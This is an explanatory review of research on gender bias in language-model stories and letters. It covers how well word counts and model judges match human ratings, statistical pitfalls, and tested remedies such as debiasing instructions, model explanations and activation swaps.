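| Role | Male | Female | Object |
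|---|---|---|---|
| Main character | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| Villain | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Helper | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Desired character | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Dispatcher | 62% | 38% | 0% |

Gemini and Claude made every main character a woman, while only one of ChatGPT's five main characters was a woman. The heroines climbed ridges, faced enemies and made hard decisions, so they might well have scored as highly agentic in a count of actions. But men often stepped in at the decisive moment. In one Gemini story, the heroine flees the villain until the man she desires saves her, and in another, a mysterious messenger interrupts the heroine's final confrontation. In Claude's stories, a man usually protected the heroine once a fight became physical. Two of ChatGPT's four heroes had to rescue a woman.

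Software can easily miss a pattern like this, because the heroine may perform most of the actions in a story but not the one that resolves it. The evidence for the pattern is thin, though. There were only 15 stories, and they were not very independent of one another. Gemini named every heroine Elara, and Claude kept writing much the same crime plot. Neither Gemini nor Claude wrote any male leads, so readers can't tell whether a hero would also have needed help. The prompt asked for a villain and a desired character, which may have encouraged rescues.

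Some of the interpretation is also strained. In another Gemini story, a female ship captain tries to save a man and fails, and the villain kills everyone. Raffini and colleagues suggest that this hints that the usual pattern is impossible to overturn. But if she had saved him it would have counted against the pattern, and if he had saved her it would have counted for it, so it is hard to see which ending could have been neutral. The firmest result is that the villains are all male, partly because counting them takes little interpretation. Stuhler found the same tendency in novels.

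A recent study of age offers a way to test the rescue pattern on a larger scale. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, collected 594 stories from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 about everyday matters such as online banking. They requested stories about an older adult, a younger adult or "a person". Claude Opus 5.5 then recorded who mainly solved the central problem and whether the main character had substantial help. Older characters often relied on younger ones, who sometimes made decisions for them, even in stories with a warm and positive tone. Repeating the requests with "a woman" and "a man" in place of the two ages would show how often each solves the problem, and would supply the male leads that the close reading lacked.

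## Whether the scores match what readers perceive

An agency score is valid if it measures agency, which repeatability doesn't guarantee. Two researchers who count the same words in the same stories will always get the same total, but that total may not match readers' judgements of which story has the more forceful characters. The obvious check is to have people read some of the stories, then compare their judgements with the scores.

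### Comparing scores with ratings

Researchers usually compare the scores with readers' judgments using a rank correlation, which shows how closely two measures agree on the order of items. Here is an invented example with five pairs of stories. Each pair has one story for a son and one for a daughter, and a positive number means the son's story has more agency.

| Pair | Difference in agency words per 1,000 | Rank by words | Average rating from three readers | Rank by readers |
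|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | 1 | −0.7 | 2 |
| B | −2 | 2 | −1.3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 1.7 | 5 |
| E | 12 | 5 | 1.0 | 4 |

If *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks, *n* is the number of pairs and there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

Four pairs have ranks that differ by one, so *ρ* = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. Identical orders would give 1, unrelated orders about 0 and opposite orders −1.

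A high correlation can hide an error that favors one gender. Suppose the word list wrongly adds 10 agency words per 1,000 to the count for every son's story. The differences become 2, 8, 11, 15 and 22, so the son's story now scores higher in every pair, although readers found more agency in the daughter's story in pairs A and B. The order hasn't changed, so the correlation is still 0.8. To catch this error, researchers also have to compare the average word difference with the average rating.

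### Readers and the bedtime stories

Muthukumarana and colleagues checked their word counts against readers' judgments of 50 pairs of bedtime stories. The stories in each pair came from the same model and had the same narrator and country, but one was for a daughter and the other for a son. Three people read both stories in full and compared them on five qualities, from −2 (much more in the first story) to +2 (much more in the second). They were told to judge the characters, their actions and the overall message, not individual words.

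The raters agreed well. Their agreement on agency, communion, ability and family ranged from 0.758 to 0.797, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was higher for career (0.850), but that figure is based on only 13 pairs.

The word counts matched these ratings for only one of the four qualities.

| Quality | Rank correlation between word counts and ratings |
|---|---|
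| Communion | 0.672 |
| Agency | 0.249 |
| Family | 0.120 |
| Ability | 0.044 |

The 95% confidence interval for communion runs from 0.466 to 0.813. The intervals for agency, family and ability all include zero, so those counts may be unrelated to what the raters perceived. The career list had only two matches in the 100 stories, too few to test.

The agency counts may have matched readers' ratings poorly because stories show agency through events. The raters' instructions defined it as initiative, independent decisions, persistence and influence over others, and a girl who climbs down a well to fetch a lost lamb shows all of these without a single word like "ambitious". Ability has the same problem, since a child can solve a riddle without the narrator calling anyone clever. Kindness may be easier to count because bedtime stories tend to name it, especially when the prompt asks for a moral.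 Noise in the counts is a less likely explanation. A typical story has about six agency words, so the counts for two similar stories will often differ by three or four by chance, but communion counts are nearly as noisy and did much better.

Stories for sons do contain 8.5% more agency words, but this is weak evidence that readers would find the characters in those stories more agentic. The 13% gap in ability words is even weaker evidence. The same doubt applies to other studies that count agency words in stories, unless they have checked their own word lists against readers' judgments. The communion result is better evidence of what readers perceive.

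Muthukumarana and colleagues also compared a combined score, agency minus communion, with the same difference in the ratings, and found a correlation of 0.492. That is respectable, but communion may account for most of it, so it doesn't show that the agency counts match what readers perceive.

With only fifty pairs, the true correlation for agency could, by a rough calculation, be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.5, so the measure could be useless or mediocre. There were only about three pairs per model, too few to tell whether the word lists work better on some models than on others. Some pairs also shared the same combination of model, narrator and country. When the researchers kept one pair from each combination, 37 remained and the communion correlation fell to 0.598.

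All three raters were native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds and fluent English, so their agreement doesn't show that parents or children elsewhere would read the stories the same way. The raters could also see whether a character was a girl or a boy, and their own expectations may have affected their scores. The researchers report agreement and correlations but not the average rating, which would be the most useful figure because it would show directly whether people found more agency in the stories for sons.

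### A language model as the reader

People are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to do the rating. Muthukumarana and colleagues gave the same 50 pairs and criteria to a model they call GPT Astra-6 and compared its scores with the median human score. They used weighted kappa, which penalises a judge in proportion to its distance from the human score:

weighted kappa = 1 − average distance / average distance expected by chance.

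If the model's scores differ from the human scores by 0.6 points on average, and chance would produce a difference of 0.9 points, kappa is 1 − 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.33. The actual values for the four well-covered qualities ranged from 0.184 to 0.359, so the model's scores were only 18% to 36% closer to the human scores than chance would put them.

Kappa can be low even when a judge gets the order right. For example, it falls if a judge favours the same stories as people but exaggerates every difference. The low values therefore show that this model's scores can't replace human scores on the same scale, but they don't show that its preferences were useless. They also come from one model on a small sample. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on a model's reading of a story, such as Sojib and colleagues' study of older characters.

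Agreement between two automatic methods is also not enough to show that scores match what readers perceive. *Dynamic Associations Between Public Risk Perception and Behavioral Responses on Weibo* (2026), a study of Chinese social media posts about a flood, trained a classifier on labels from a word list. The two methods overlapped by more than 80% for posts expressing trust, but the classifier had learned the word list's mistakes as well as its correct labels. Against independent human labels, the word list scored 0.416 and the classifier 0.371, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

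### Rating warmth and competence one sentence at a time

Ayesh and colleagues collected ratings of single social media posts. Less happens in a post than in a whole story, so posts are easier to rate and it is easier to see where people and programs disagree. Each of the 1,633 items pairs a post with a target, and raters judged how the post's author seemed to regard that target. Hillary Clinton was the target of 617 posts, Donald Trump of 409 and women in general of 313. The rest concerned Barack Obama, religious people, atheists and climate activists.

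The researchers recruited 210 fluent English speakers, mostly from the United States and Britain. Between four and seven people rated each post on trust, sociability or competence, using a scale from −3 to +3 where 0 meant neutral or not expressed. Each task covered only one quality. To catch careless work, the researchers inserted instructions to pick a particular score and mixed in some of 229 posts with fairly clear answers. They reviewed all the work of anyone who got more than 20% of those wrong, and usually discarded it.

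All raters chose the same number in only 3% of cases, and all agreed on whether the score was positive, negative or zero in 27%. Their average scores were more consistent. When the researchers repeatedly split the raters into two random halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. Agreement between individual raters was much better for politicians than for groups. For women, the target that matters most for research on gender, it was no higher than 0.41 on any of the three qualities.

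The definition of competence may have made it harder to rate. It included power, dominance and control as well as ability, and the instructions said that a villain or dictator counts as competent. In one practice example, Clinton scored +2 for competence because the post accused her of hiding emails, which takes planning. Many readers would not call that competence, although they might well call it agency.

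Ayesh and colleagues did not test any of the warmth dictionaries. The closest method they tested was a simple program that learned a weight for each word from the rated posts and ignored word order. They compared it with BERTweet, a small language model that they trained on the same posts, and with larger models that followed written instructions.

| Measure | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
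| Word weights, correlation with raters | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| BERTweet, correlation with raters | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Always guessing the most common score, exact matches | 22% | 26% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, exact matches | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| Always guessing the most common score, within one point | 58% | 67% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, within one point | 91% | 92% | 80% |

BERTweet's large advantage suggests that much of what readers perceive depends on how words combine. A published dictionary might do better than the word-weight program because it contains far more words, or worse because nobody has fitted it to these posts. No model matched the human score exactly in even half of the cases, but an exact match is a harsh test when there are seven possible scores and raters disagree. GPT-4o was usually close. The newer GPT-5.2 was no better overall, and adding worked examples to the instructions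 made most of the models worse on at least some qualities.

The scores may partly reflect whether the author liked the target, rather than warmth or competence specifically. Trust and sociability ratings correlated at 0.79, and competence correlated with each of them at about 0.67. All three also correlated with how positive the post was, at 0.61 to 0.73. A program could therefore do fairly well just by detecting whether the author liked the target. Such a program would be little use for stories about women and men, where most descriptions are flattering and the question is which kind of flattery each gets. In 159 cases, the average ratings did point in different directions. For example, raters scored a post comparing Trump to Hitler −3 for trust and +2 for competence. Posts like these are a better test of whether a program can separate the qualities.

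### Short tests and realistic tasks

Some researchers measure bias with short tests instead of stories, such as asking which word a model would put after "The nurse is". These tests are quick to run, but they are useful only if they predict what the model does in longer texts. Lum and colleagues tested whether they do in *Bias in Language Models*, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and was published in 2025.

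They chose bias about gender and occupation, meaning how often a model makes a nurse female or a mechanic male. For each of 40 occupations, they asked models for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short exercises for people learning English. Pronouns decided whether a text counted as male or female. The researchers then calculated three scores, each averaged over the occupations:

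neutrality = average of |share male − share female|

skew = average of (share male − share female)

stereotype = average of (share matching the stereotype − share contradicting it).

A model can look unbiased on one score and heavily biased on another. If it makes 80% of nurses female and 80% of mechanics male, its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.6, but its skew is zero because the imbalances in the two jobs cancel out.

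The preprint compared seven models, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The short test for neutrality and skew measured the probability of male and female words after a phrase such as "accountant is". The short test for stereotypes was a set of pronoun puzzles, such as whether "he" in a sentence about a physician and a secretary refers to the physician. The preprint reported "no correspondence" between the short tests and the realistic tasks. The published version, *Bias in Language Models*, replaced the puzzles with the sentence-completion test and gave these rank correlations for the same seven models.

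| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. On the short test, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored as the least biased of the three sizes on every measure, but it was the least biased in only three of the nine realistic comparisons, the number expected by chance. Some of these choices are odd because Lum and colleagues treat the lowest skew as the least biased, so a model that made every character female would count as the least biased.

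The published version more cautiously reports no *significant* correlation. That caution is justified because, with seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a true correlation of 0.6 would usually go undetected. The models also came from only two families. The study is too limited to show that the short tests are worthless, though it gives no reason to trust them.

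Lum and colleagues checked two other explanations. They tried ten wordings of the short test and ten of each realistic prompt on the Llama models, and the correlations across occupations stayed low. The short test's results varied more with the wording than those of the realistic tasks did. They also checked whether models were repeatedly producing nearly the same text, and found reasonable variety even in the most repetitive groups.

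Results on the realistic tasks hardly predicted one another either. With GPT-4 and Mixtral added, the average correlations between tasks ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 across nine models. This is again a small sample, but Wan and Chang also found that a model's ranking can change with the task: Llama 3 had the highest variance in professor reviews and the lowest in biographies. The correlation study measured which gender a model gives a character, not how the model describes that character, so it is only indirect evidence about warmth and agency. Still, anyone who wants to use a short test or a set of biographies to predict how a model writes bedtime stories would first have to show that the prediction works.

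### Sentences that mislead a score

Readers also notice things that automatic scores get wrong in predictable ways.

Word lists can miscount words that have more than one meaning. In "Nora was the kind of girl who slammed doors", a list that includes "kind" counts the word as communion. If models write "the kind of girl who" more often than "the kind of boy who", the scores will make heroines seem warmer than they are. *Choosing the Right Words* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) studied word counts of happiness and similar states in social media and found that ambiguity was the most common source of error. Automatically removing highly ambiguous words made the counts more precise. But a list without "kind" also misses real kindness, so it may be better to read a sample of matches for each gender and compare the error rates.

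A program that scores whole sentences can use the surrounding words instead. In *BERTAgent* (2025), Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues trained a language model on texts that people had rated for agency. In its published examples, BERTAgent gives −0.03 to a sentence about a car that runs on "gasoline with lead" and 0.58 to one about a politician who "will lead us". In four validation studies, its scores matched related measures more closely than earlier tools' scores did, and were less related to measures of other things.

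A scorer can miss that a sentence denies a trait. In "Nobody in the village had ever called Tess brave", a simple rule that looks for negation within three words of "brave" would miss "nobody" and count Tess as brave. Researchers can test for this error with pairs of sentences that differ only in the denial. BERTAgent passes one such test, scoring a "hard working individual" at 0.44 and a "hardly working" one at −0.57. But it also scores "struggling to achieve my goals" at −0.67, even though a heroine who struggles towards her goal for most of a story is not passive.

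Word counts and sentence classifiers can miss it when a character loses a trait later in the plot. In "The fearless captain handed over her ship and never gave another order," a word count includes "fearless" but misses the surrender. A sentence classifier may classify this example correctly, but it scores each sentence separately, so it would miss the change in a story where the captain is fearless in the first paragraph and obedient in the last. Scoring the beginning and end of a story separately would expose some of these reversals. To find the rest, someone has to read the whole story, as the bedtime-story raters did.

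Word lists misread irony. Any list that contains "generous" counts "How generous of Victor to leave his sister the washing-up" as a sign of Victor's warmth. Larger models also make this mistake. Ayesh and colleagues explained sarcasm in their instructions, but when they added worked examples, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 often took ironic posts literally or marked them as neutral. The best remedy is to have people check a sample and estimate how often this happens. Such errors are probably rare in bedtime stories and common in satire.

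A count of agency words across a character's whole story can include words that describe someone else. In "Leila packed a lunch for her ambitious brother," "ambitious" would count toward Leila's agency score. A parser can attach the word to her brother instead, but Riveter's errors are a reason to test such software first on stories like those in the study.

### When the statistics mislead

Even when the scores are valid, testing many categories can produce a false finding by chance. Researchers commonly use Holm's correction to address this. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less than that number, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, they raise it to match.

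| Original p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

Three of these four results were significant before correction for multiple tests, but only one remained significant afterward. The correction works only if it covers all the tests the researchers ran. Muthukumarana and colleagues, for instance, applied it separately to each model's results, so a reader who picks the most striking result from the 15 models has less protection against false positives than the adjusted p-value implies.

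Repeated texts cause a different problem. Ten stories from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so they contain less information than ten stories from ten prompts. If *m* is the number of stories per prompt and *r* is the correlation between stories from the same prompt, then

effective number of stories = actual number / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

If 100 stories come from ten prompts, ten stories each, and stories from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, they give about as much information as 27 independent stories (100 / 3.7). A test that treats all 100 as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty. Pooling the stories from each prompt and comparing prompts rather than individual stories corrects this. Muthukumarana and colleagues took this approach, pooling the stories for each combination of model, narrator and country and resampling whole combinations to calculate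 their confidence intervals.

A classifier can also look better than it is if the same text appears in both the training and the test data, because it can succeed by memorizing that text. Many posts in the dataset of Ayesh and colleagues appear more than once with different targets, so for BERTweet they kept all copies of a post together in either the training data or the test data.

In a very large sample, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. Stories for sons had 1.7% more morality words than stories for daughters, a difference that was easily significant. For stories of typical length, that is about one extra morality word in every ten stories. Researchers should report the size of a difference in terms a reader can picture, and decide beforehand what size is too small to matter.

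When testing whether the narrator's gender changes the gap between sons and daughters, Muthukumarana and colleagues treated log-rate ratios between −0.10 and 0.10, or roughly 10% either way, as limited in size. If they had applied the same limit to their main results, the agency gap (0.082) and the communion gap (−0.069) would have fallen inside it, and the gaps in sociability, ability and assertiveness would have fallen outside. The limit is a matter of judgement, and small differences may add up over hundreds of stories. It would be better to base the limit on how large a gap in word rates has to be before most readers notice that one story is warmer than the other.

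## Effects on people and attempts to reduce the difference

Most research on language models measures only the text. To show an effect on people, a study has to measure what they decide, write or believe, because a reader could notice that one letter or story is warmer than another without acting differently.

### Communal letters and hiring

The main evidence on hiring comes from human-written recommendation letters. *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009) compared how referees described women and men applying for academic jobs. The sample was 624 letters for 194 applicants to eight junior posts at an American university, according to a news summary, *Recommendation letters could cost women jobs, promotions* (2010). Referees described the women as more communal and less agentic than the men. In a second study, communal descriptions were associated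 with worse hiring decisions based on the letters.

This correlation doesn't show that the praise for kindness itself made committees rate the letters lower. A referee with little to say about an applicant's research may fill the letter with remarks about how pleasant the applicant is, and a hiring committee would then mark it down for the lack of detail about the research. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show people the same letter with and without the praise for kindness.

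In a follow-up, *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, 305 professors evaluated letters. According to *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of research on women academics, a single doubting sentence in an otherwise positive letter lowered ratings of the applicant's competence. One example is the remark that a woman is "unlikely to become a superstar" but is very solid. Because the study tested expressions of doubt instead of communal language, it doesn't show how describing an applicant as warm affects ratings.

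Researchers also disagree about how often human referees write differently about women. In *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2023) analysed 12,000 letters for more than 3,700 candidates for economics jobs and found more "grindstone" terms, which stress hard work, in the women's letters. But *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* found no overall gender difference in 431 letters for applicants to neurology training. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* describes a study of 735 radiology applicants in which women's letters were more agentic than men's, possibly because many agentic words concerned competence.

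The claim that ChatGPT's letters keep women from getting jobs combines two findings about different letters. Madera and colleagues' result doesn't show whether a gap as small as the one in GPT-3.5's biography-based letters would affect anyone's chances of being hired.

### Writing with predictive text

Experimental evidence indicates that a model's suggestions change what people write. Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people complete seven short stories on their phones. While writing, 340 of them saw up to three next-word suggestions, as on an ordinary phone keyboard, and 74 saw none. The suggestions came from Llama 2 7B, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour certain kinds of character. In one story, which began "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that", the model steered the writer towards either a male or a female doctor.

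The table shows women as a percentage of the characters with a clear gender, calculated from the published ratios.

| Character | No suggestions | Model suggests a man | Model suggests a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |
| Detective | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |

Suggestions of a male character made no significant difference, because most people already wrote about men. Suggestions of a female character had a large effect, but women still didn't outnumber men in any of the three stories. For doctors, the remaining gap could be due to chance. The figures for people who wrote without suggestions are rough, because those people wrote about only three female presidents in total.

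Baumler and Daumé used the detective results to estimate what would happen with a more balanced model. If the model suggests a woman in a share *s* of stories, and the effect grows in a straight line, then

expected share of women = 8.9% + *s* × (42.2% − 8.9%).

With a model that suggests women and men equally often (*s* = 0.5), about 25.5% of detectives would be female. The model would have to suggest a woman 52% of the time to match the actual share of women among American detectives in 2023, which was 26.3%. Both estimates assume a straight line between the two extremes, because the experiment tested nothing in between. The model also never deliberately offered "he" and "she" side by side, as a real keyboard might.

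The researchers call the results with only female suggestions an upper bound on what correcting a model can achieve. This is reasonable for single-word suggestions, but they acknowledge that a program that suggests whole paragraphs could have more influence.

Suggestions about personality had less consistent effects. People largely ignored suggestions that the president was threatening, and only 8 of the 162 stories written with them had a threatening president. When the model suggested a woman, people wrote more benevolent female presidents, whether it had suggested benevolence or threat. Assertiveness was easier to change. In a story about a student called Abby, suggestions that she was competitive significantly increased the number of competitive Abbys, and suggestions that she was unassertive increased the number of unassertive ones. However, people took longer to decide about competitive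 words for Abby than for a student called John.

The experiment measured the stories participants wrote, not whether their beliefs changed. The researchers asked participants afterwards how their closest friends viewed women and men, but used the answers to explain what participants had written. For instance, participants who said their friends saw women as more competent than men wrote more female detectives when the model suggested them.

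Differences in the stories don't by themselves show an effect on readers. Baumler and Daumé worry particularly about children, and cite earlier research that reading material shapes children's attitudes and behaviour. This makes an effect plausible, but Muthukumarana and colleagues say that their results don't establish psychological harm to children. Researchers could test for an effect directly by randomly assigning children to hear different sets of model-written stories for several weeks, then asking them what girls and boys can do. Each child would need to hear many stories, because the average difference between a daughter's story and a son's is small.

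### Telling a model not to be biased

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to avoid bias. Wan and Chang, whose benchmark compares the shares of agentic and communal sentences, repeated it with each request also telling the model to "ensure that you display no biases in language agency across gender or race". The table shows how many percentage points higher the agency gap was for men than for women.

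| Model and text | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| GPT-3.5, professor reviews | 6.6 | −5.1 |
| GPT-3.5, reference letters | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Mistral, biographies | 10.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral, professor reviews | 8.1 | 15.3 |
| Mistral, reference letters | 10.9 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3, professor reviews | 11.5 | 3.0 |
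| Llama 3, reference letters | 9.5 | 6.8 |

The difference shrank in seven of the nine cases, and its average size fell from 9.3 points to 7.3. In GPT-3.5's professor reviews it reversed, and women's reviews became more agentic than men's. The published table omits the minus sign for this difference, but the percentages beside it show the reversal.

The benchmark's main score, the variance, makes these changes look larger. For GPT-3.5's letters, the variance fell by 93%, from 43.56 to 3.15, while the underlying difference fell by 75%. For Mistral's professor reviews, the variance more than tripled, from 36.61 to 122.53, while the underlying difference almost doubled.

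Wan and Chang conclude that the instruction fails to solve the problem and often makes it worse. Clear differences did remain in most cases. The claim that the instruction often makes the problem worse describes the gender results poorly, but it fits the results for race better. The variance between racial groups rose in four of the nine cases, and the variance between groups defined by both race and gender rose in five. Among the failures they highlight, the difference between men and women in GPT-3.5's biographies of Black people grew from 3.4 points to 18.7. In its reviews of White professors, a difference of 5.6 points in men's favour changed to 16.8 points in women's favour. Wan and Chang used only 75 requests for each of these professor groups and ran them three times, so some of the swings may be chance.

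The difference can also shrink without women's letters getting better. In GPT-3.5's letters, it shrank because the share of agentic sentences fell more for men (from 57.9% to 53.1%) than for women (from 53.3% to 52.0%). In Llama 3's letters, the share rose from 60.2% to 67.8% for men and from 55.5% to 64.5% for women. If agentic language helps applicants, Llama 3's change was more useful to women than GPT-3.5's, although it left a larger difference between men and women.

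Wan and Chang tested only one wording of the instruction. "Language agency" is a researchers' term, and a model may not associate it with the choice of achievements in a letter. A request to cover the same kinds of achievement for every candidate would better test whether instructions can work.

### Using a model's own explanations

In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked a model for 24 very short stories about workers in an occupational group, such as management, and counted the characters' genders and ethnicities. They gave the model these counts and asked it to explain them. They then asked for 24 new stories with a balance of genders and ethnicities, and included the explanation in the request. For comparison, they also asked for balanced stories without including an explanation.

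They did this for 25 occupational groups and three models, which gave 5,400 stories. The table shows how many of the 25 groups had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Plain request | Request for balance | Balance and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the explanation improved Claude's results, but the other two models did better with the simple request for balance. Women already made up 51.5% of each model's characters under the plain request, so there was little imbalance to correct. The measure is also strict, since a group with 13 women and 11 men counts as unbalanced. GPT-4 Turbo's share of women moved slightly further from half, to 53.8%.

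The method seems to work better for combinations of ethnicity and gender. Dimgba and colleagues divided each combination's share of the characters by its target share, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. For Claude, the average ratios ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 with the simple request and from 0.7 to 1.3 with the explanation. The improvement was statistically significant for all three models. But unlike the simple request, the request with the explanation also asked for balanced genders *within each ethnicity*, which could account for some or all of the improvement.

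These changes are in which characters appear, and there is much less evidence about how the models portray them. In stories about Asian and Pacific Islander characters, Claude's common descriptive words changed, for example, from "patient" and "explained" to "optimized" and "led". Dimgba and colleagues read this as a shift towards agency. But they didn't compare women with men, so the method could balance the cast without making descriptions of women any less communal. The explanations may also have introduced some of the new words, especially if they discussed leadership.

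An explanation that helps reduce the difference is not necessarily true. The model had just received the counts and could write a plausible explanation without access to what caused them. Dimgba and colleagues say they treat the explanations as text, not as evidence of human-like reasoning, although elsewhere they write of guiding the model's "internal reasoning". They could test whether an explanation's truth matters by giving the model a false one of the same length. If the false one worked equally well, the benefit would come from pointing out the imbalance.

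### Swapping a model's internal activity

Muthukumarana and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model Llama 3.2 3B. This model represents each token in a prompt as a list of numbers, which it revises in 28 successive layers. The researchers recorded the list for the prompt's last token after layers 7, 14 and 21. A classifier given these numbers correctly identified whether the story was for a daughter or a son at least 99.75% of the time, even for countries that were not in its training data. This is unsurprising, because the prompt states the child's gender.

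They then tested whether these numbers affect the story. While the model read a prompt for a son, they replaced the last token's list with the one from the matching prompt for a daughter, and they also did the reverse. As a control, they changed the list by the same amount in a random direction. They used 96 combinations of country and narrator, with five stories for each version, and measured

effect of swap = word rate after the swap − word rate after the random change.

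Without any swap, sons' stories had 4.8 more agency words and 9.0 fewer communion words per 1,000 tokens than daughters' stories. If the swapped numbers accounted for the whole difference, a son's story written with a daughter's numbers should lose about 4.8 agency words and gain about 9.0 communion words. The swaps produced no such change, and none of the 12 comparisons (three layers, two directions and two categories of word) was significant. The smallest p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.744.

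The confidence intervals rule out a full transfer at any of the three layers. The swap could still have had a modest effect, up to about half the agency difference or a fifth of the communion difference, that the experiment was too small to detect.

The recipient's gender must affect the stories, because it is the only thing that differs between the matched prompts, but how it does so is unknown. When the model writes a new word, it can draw on the numbers for every token in the prompt, including the one that states the child's gender. The researchers changed only the last token's numbers, at one layer at a time, so the original information was still available elsewhere. The result therefore doesn't rule out a role for the model's internal representation of gender, but it shows that being able to read a fact from a set of numbers doesn't prove that those numbers drive the output. A developer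 who tried to remove the difference by editing only this part of the model would probably fail.

### What would count as fair

All these remedies need a goal, and there are at least three possible ones: describing everyone the same way, offering everyone the same range of roles, and giving users what they want.

The case for identical description is strongest for reference letters. If two applicants have the same record, there is no good reason to praise one for leadership and the other for warmth, and doing so will mislead an employer who compares the letters. Identical description is also the easiest goal to check, for example with Wan and Chang's score. But a model can get a perfect score by making everyone's letter worse. It could also describe male and female characters identically and still leave female animals out of nearly every story. In fiction, requiring identical description would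 rule out a story about a woman who faces sexism at work.

Muthukumarana and colleagues propose something closer to an equal range of roles. They think that if a request doesn't mention a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities and roles in the stories. This lets stories differ while protecting what matters most to a child, hearing about brave girls and gentle boys as well as the reverse. This standard is harder to measure, and the researchers accept that their word counts can't establish that a model restricts roles.

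Developers who want an equal range for female and male characters must also decide how many of each to aim for. Dimgba and colleagues aim for equal numbers of women and men in every occupational group, arguing that equal visibility counters stereotypes and historical bias. A developer could instead match the workforce, which would make about a quarter of detectives women instead of half. Baumler and Daumé leave the choice open because it depends on what the system is for.

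The argument for following the user's wishes is that a parent knows their child better than the model does. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men about ChatGPT's responses, including stories about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or "a person". Participants suggested that ChatGPT ask clarifying questions and write in equal depth about every gender. The stories about "a person" were more generic than the others, which is a drawback of removing gender from a request. But non-binary participants found some of the more specific responses condescending and stereotyped.

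A model that tries to follow the user's wishes has little guidance when the user hasn't expressed any. If it responds to "Write a story for my daughter" with more kindness and less adventure, it is relying on a stereotype, because the user asked for neither. The daughter may also want a different story than her parent does.

The best target seems to depend on the task. Identical treatment suits letters about people with the same record, and an equal range of roles suits stories for children whose interests the model doesn't know. The model should write a story about a shy girl who looks after her grandmother if a father asks for one, but it should not give that story to every daughter whose parent asks only for a bedtime story.
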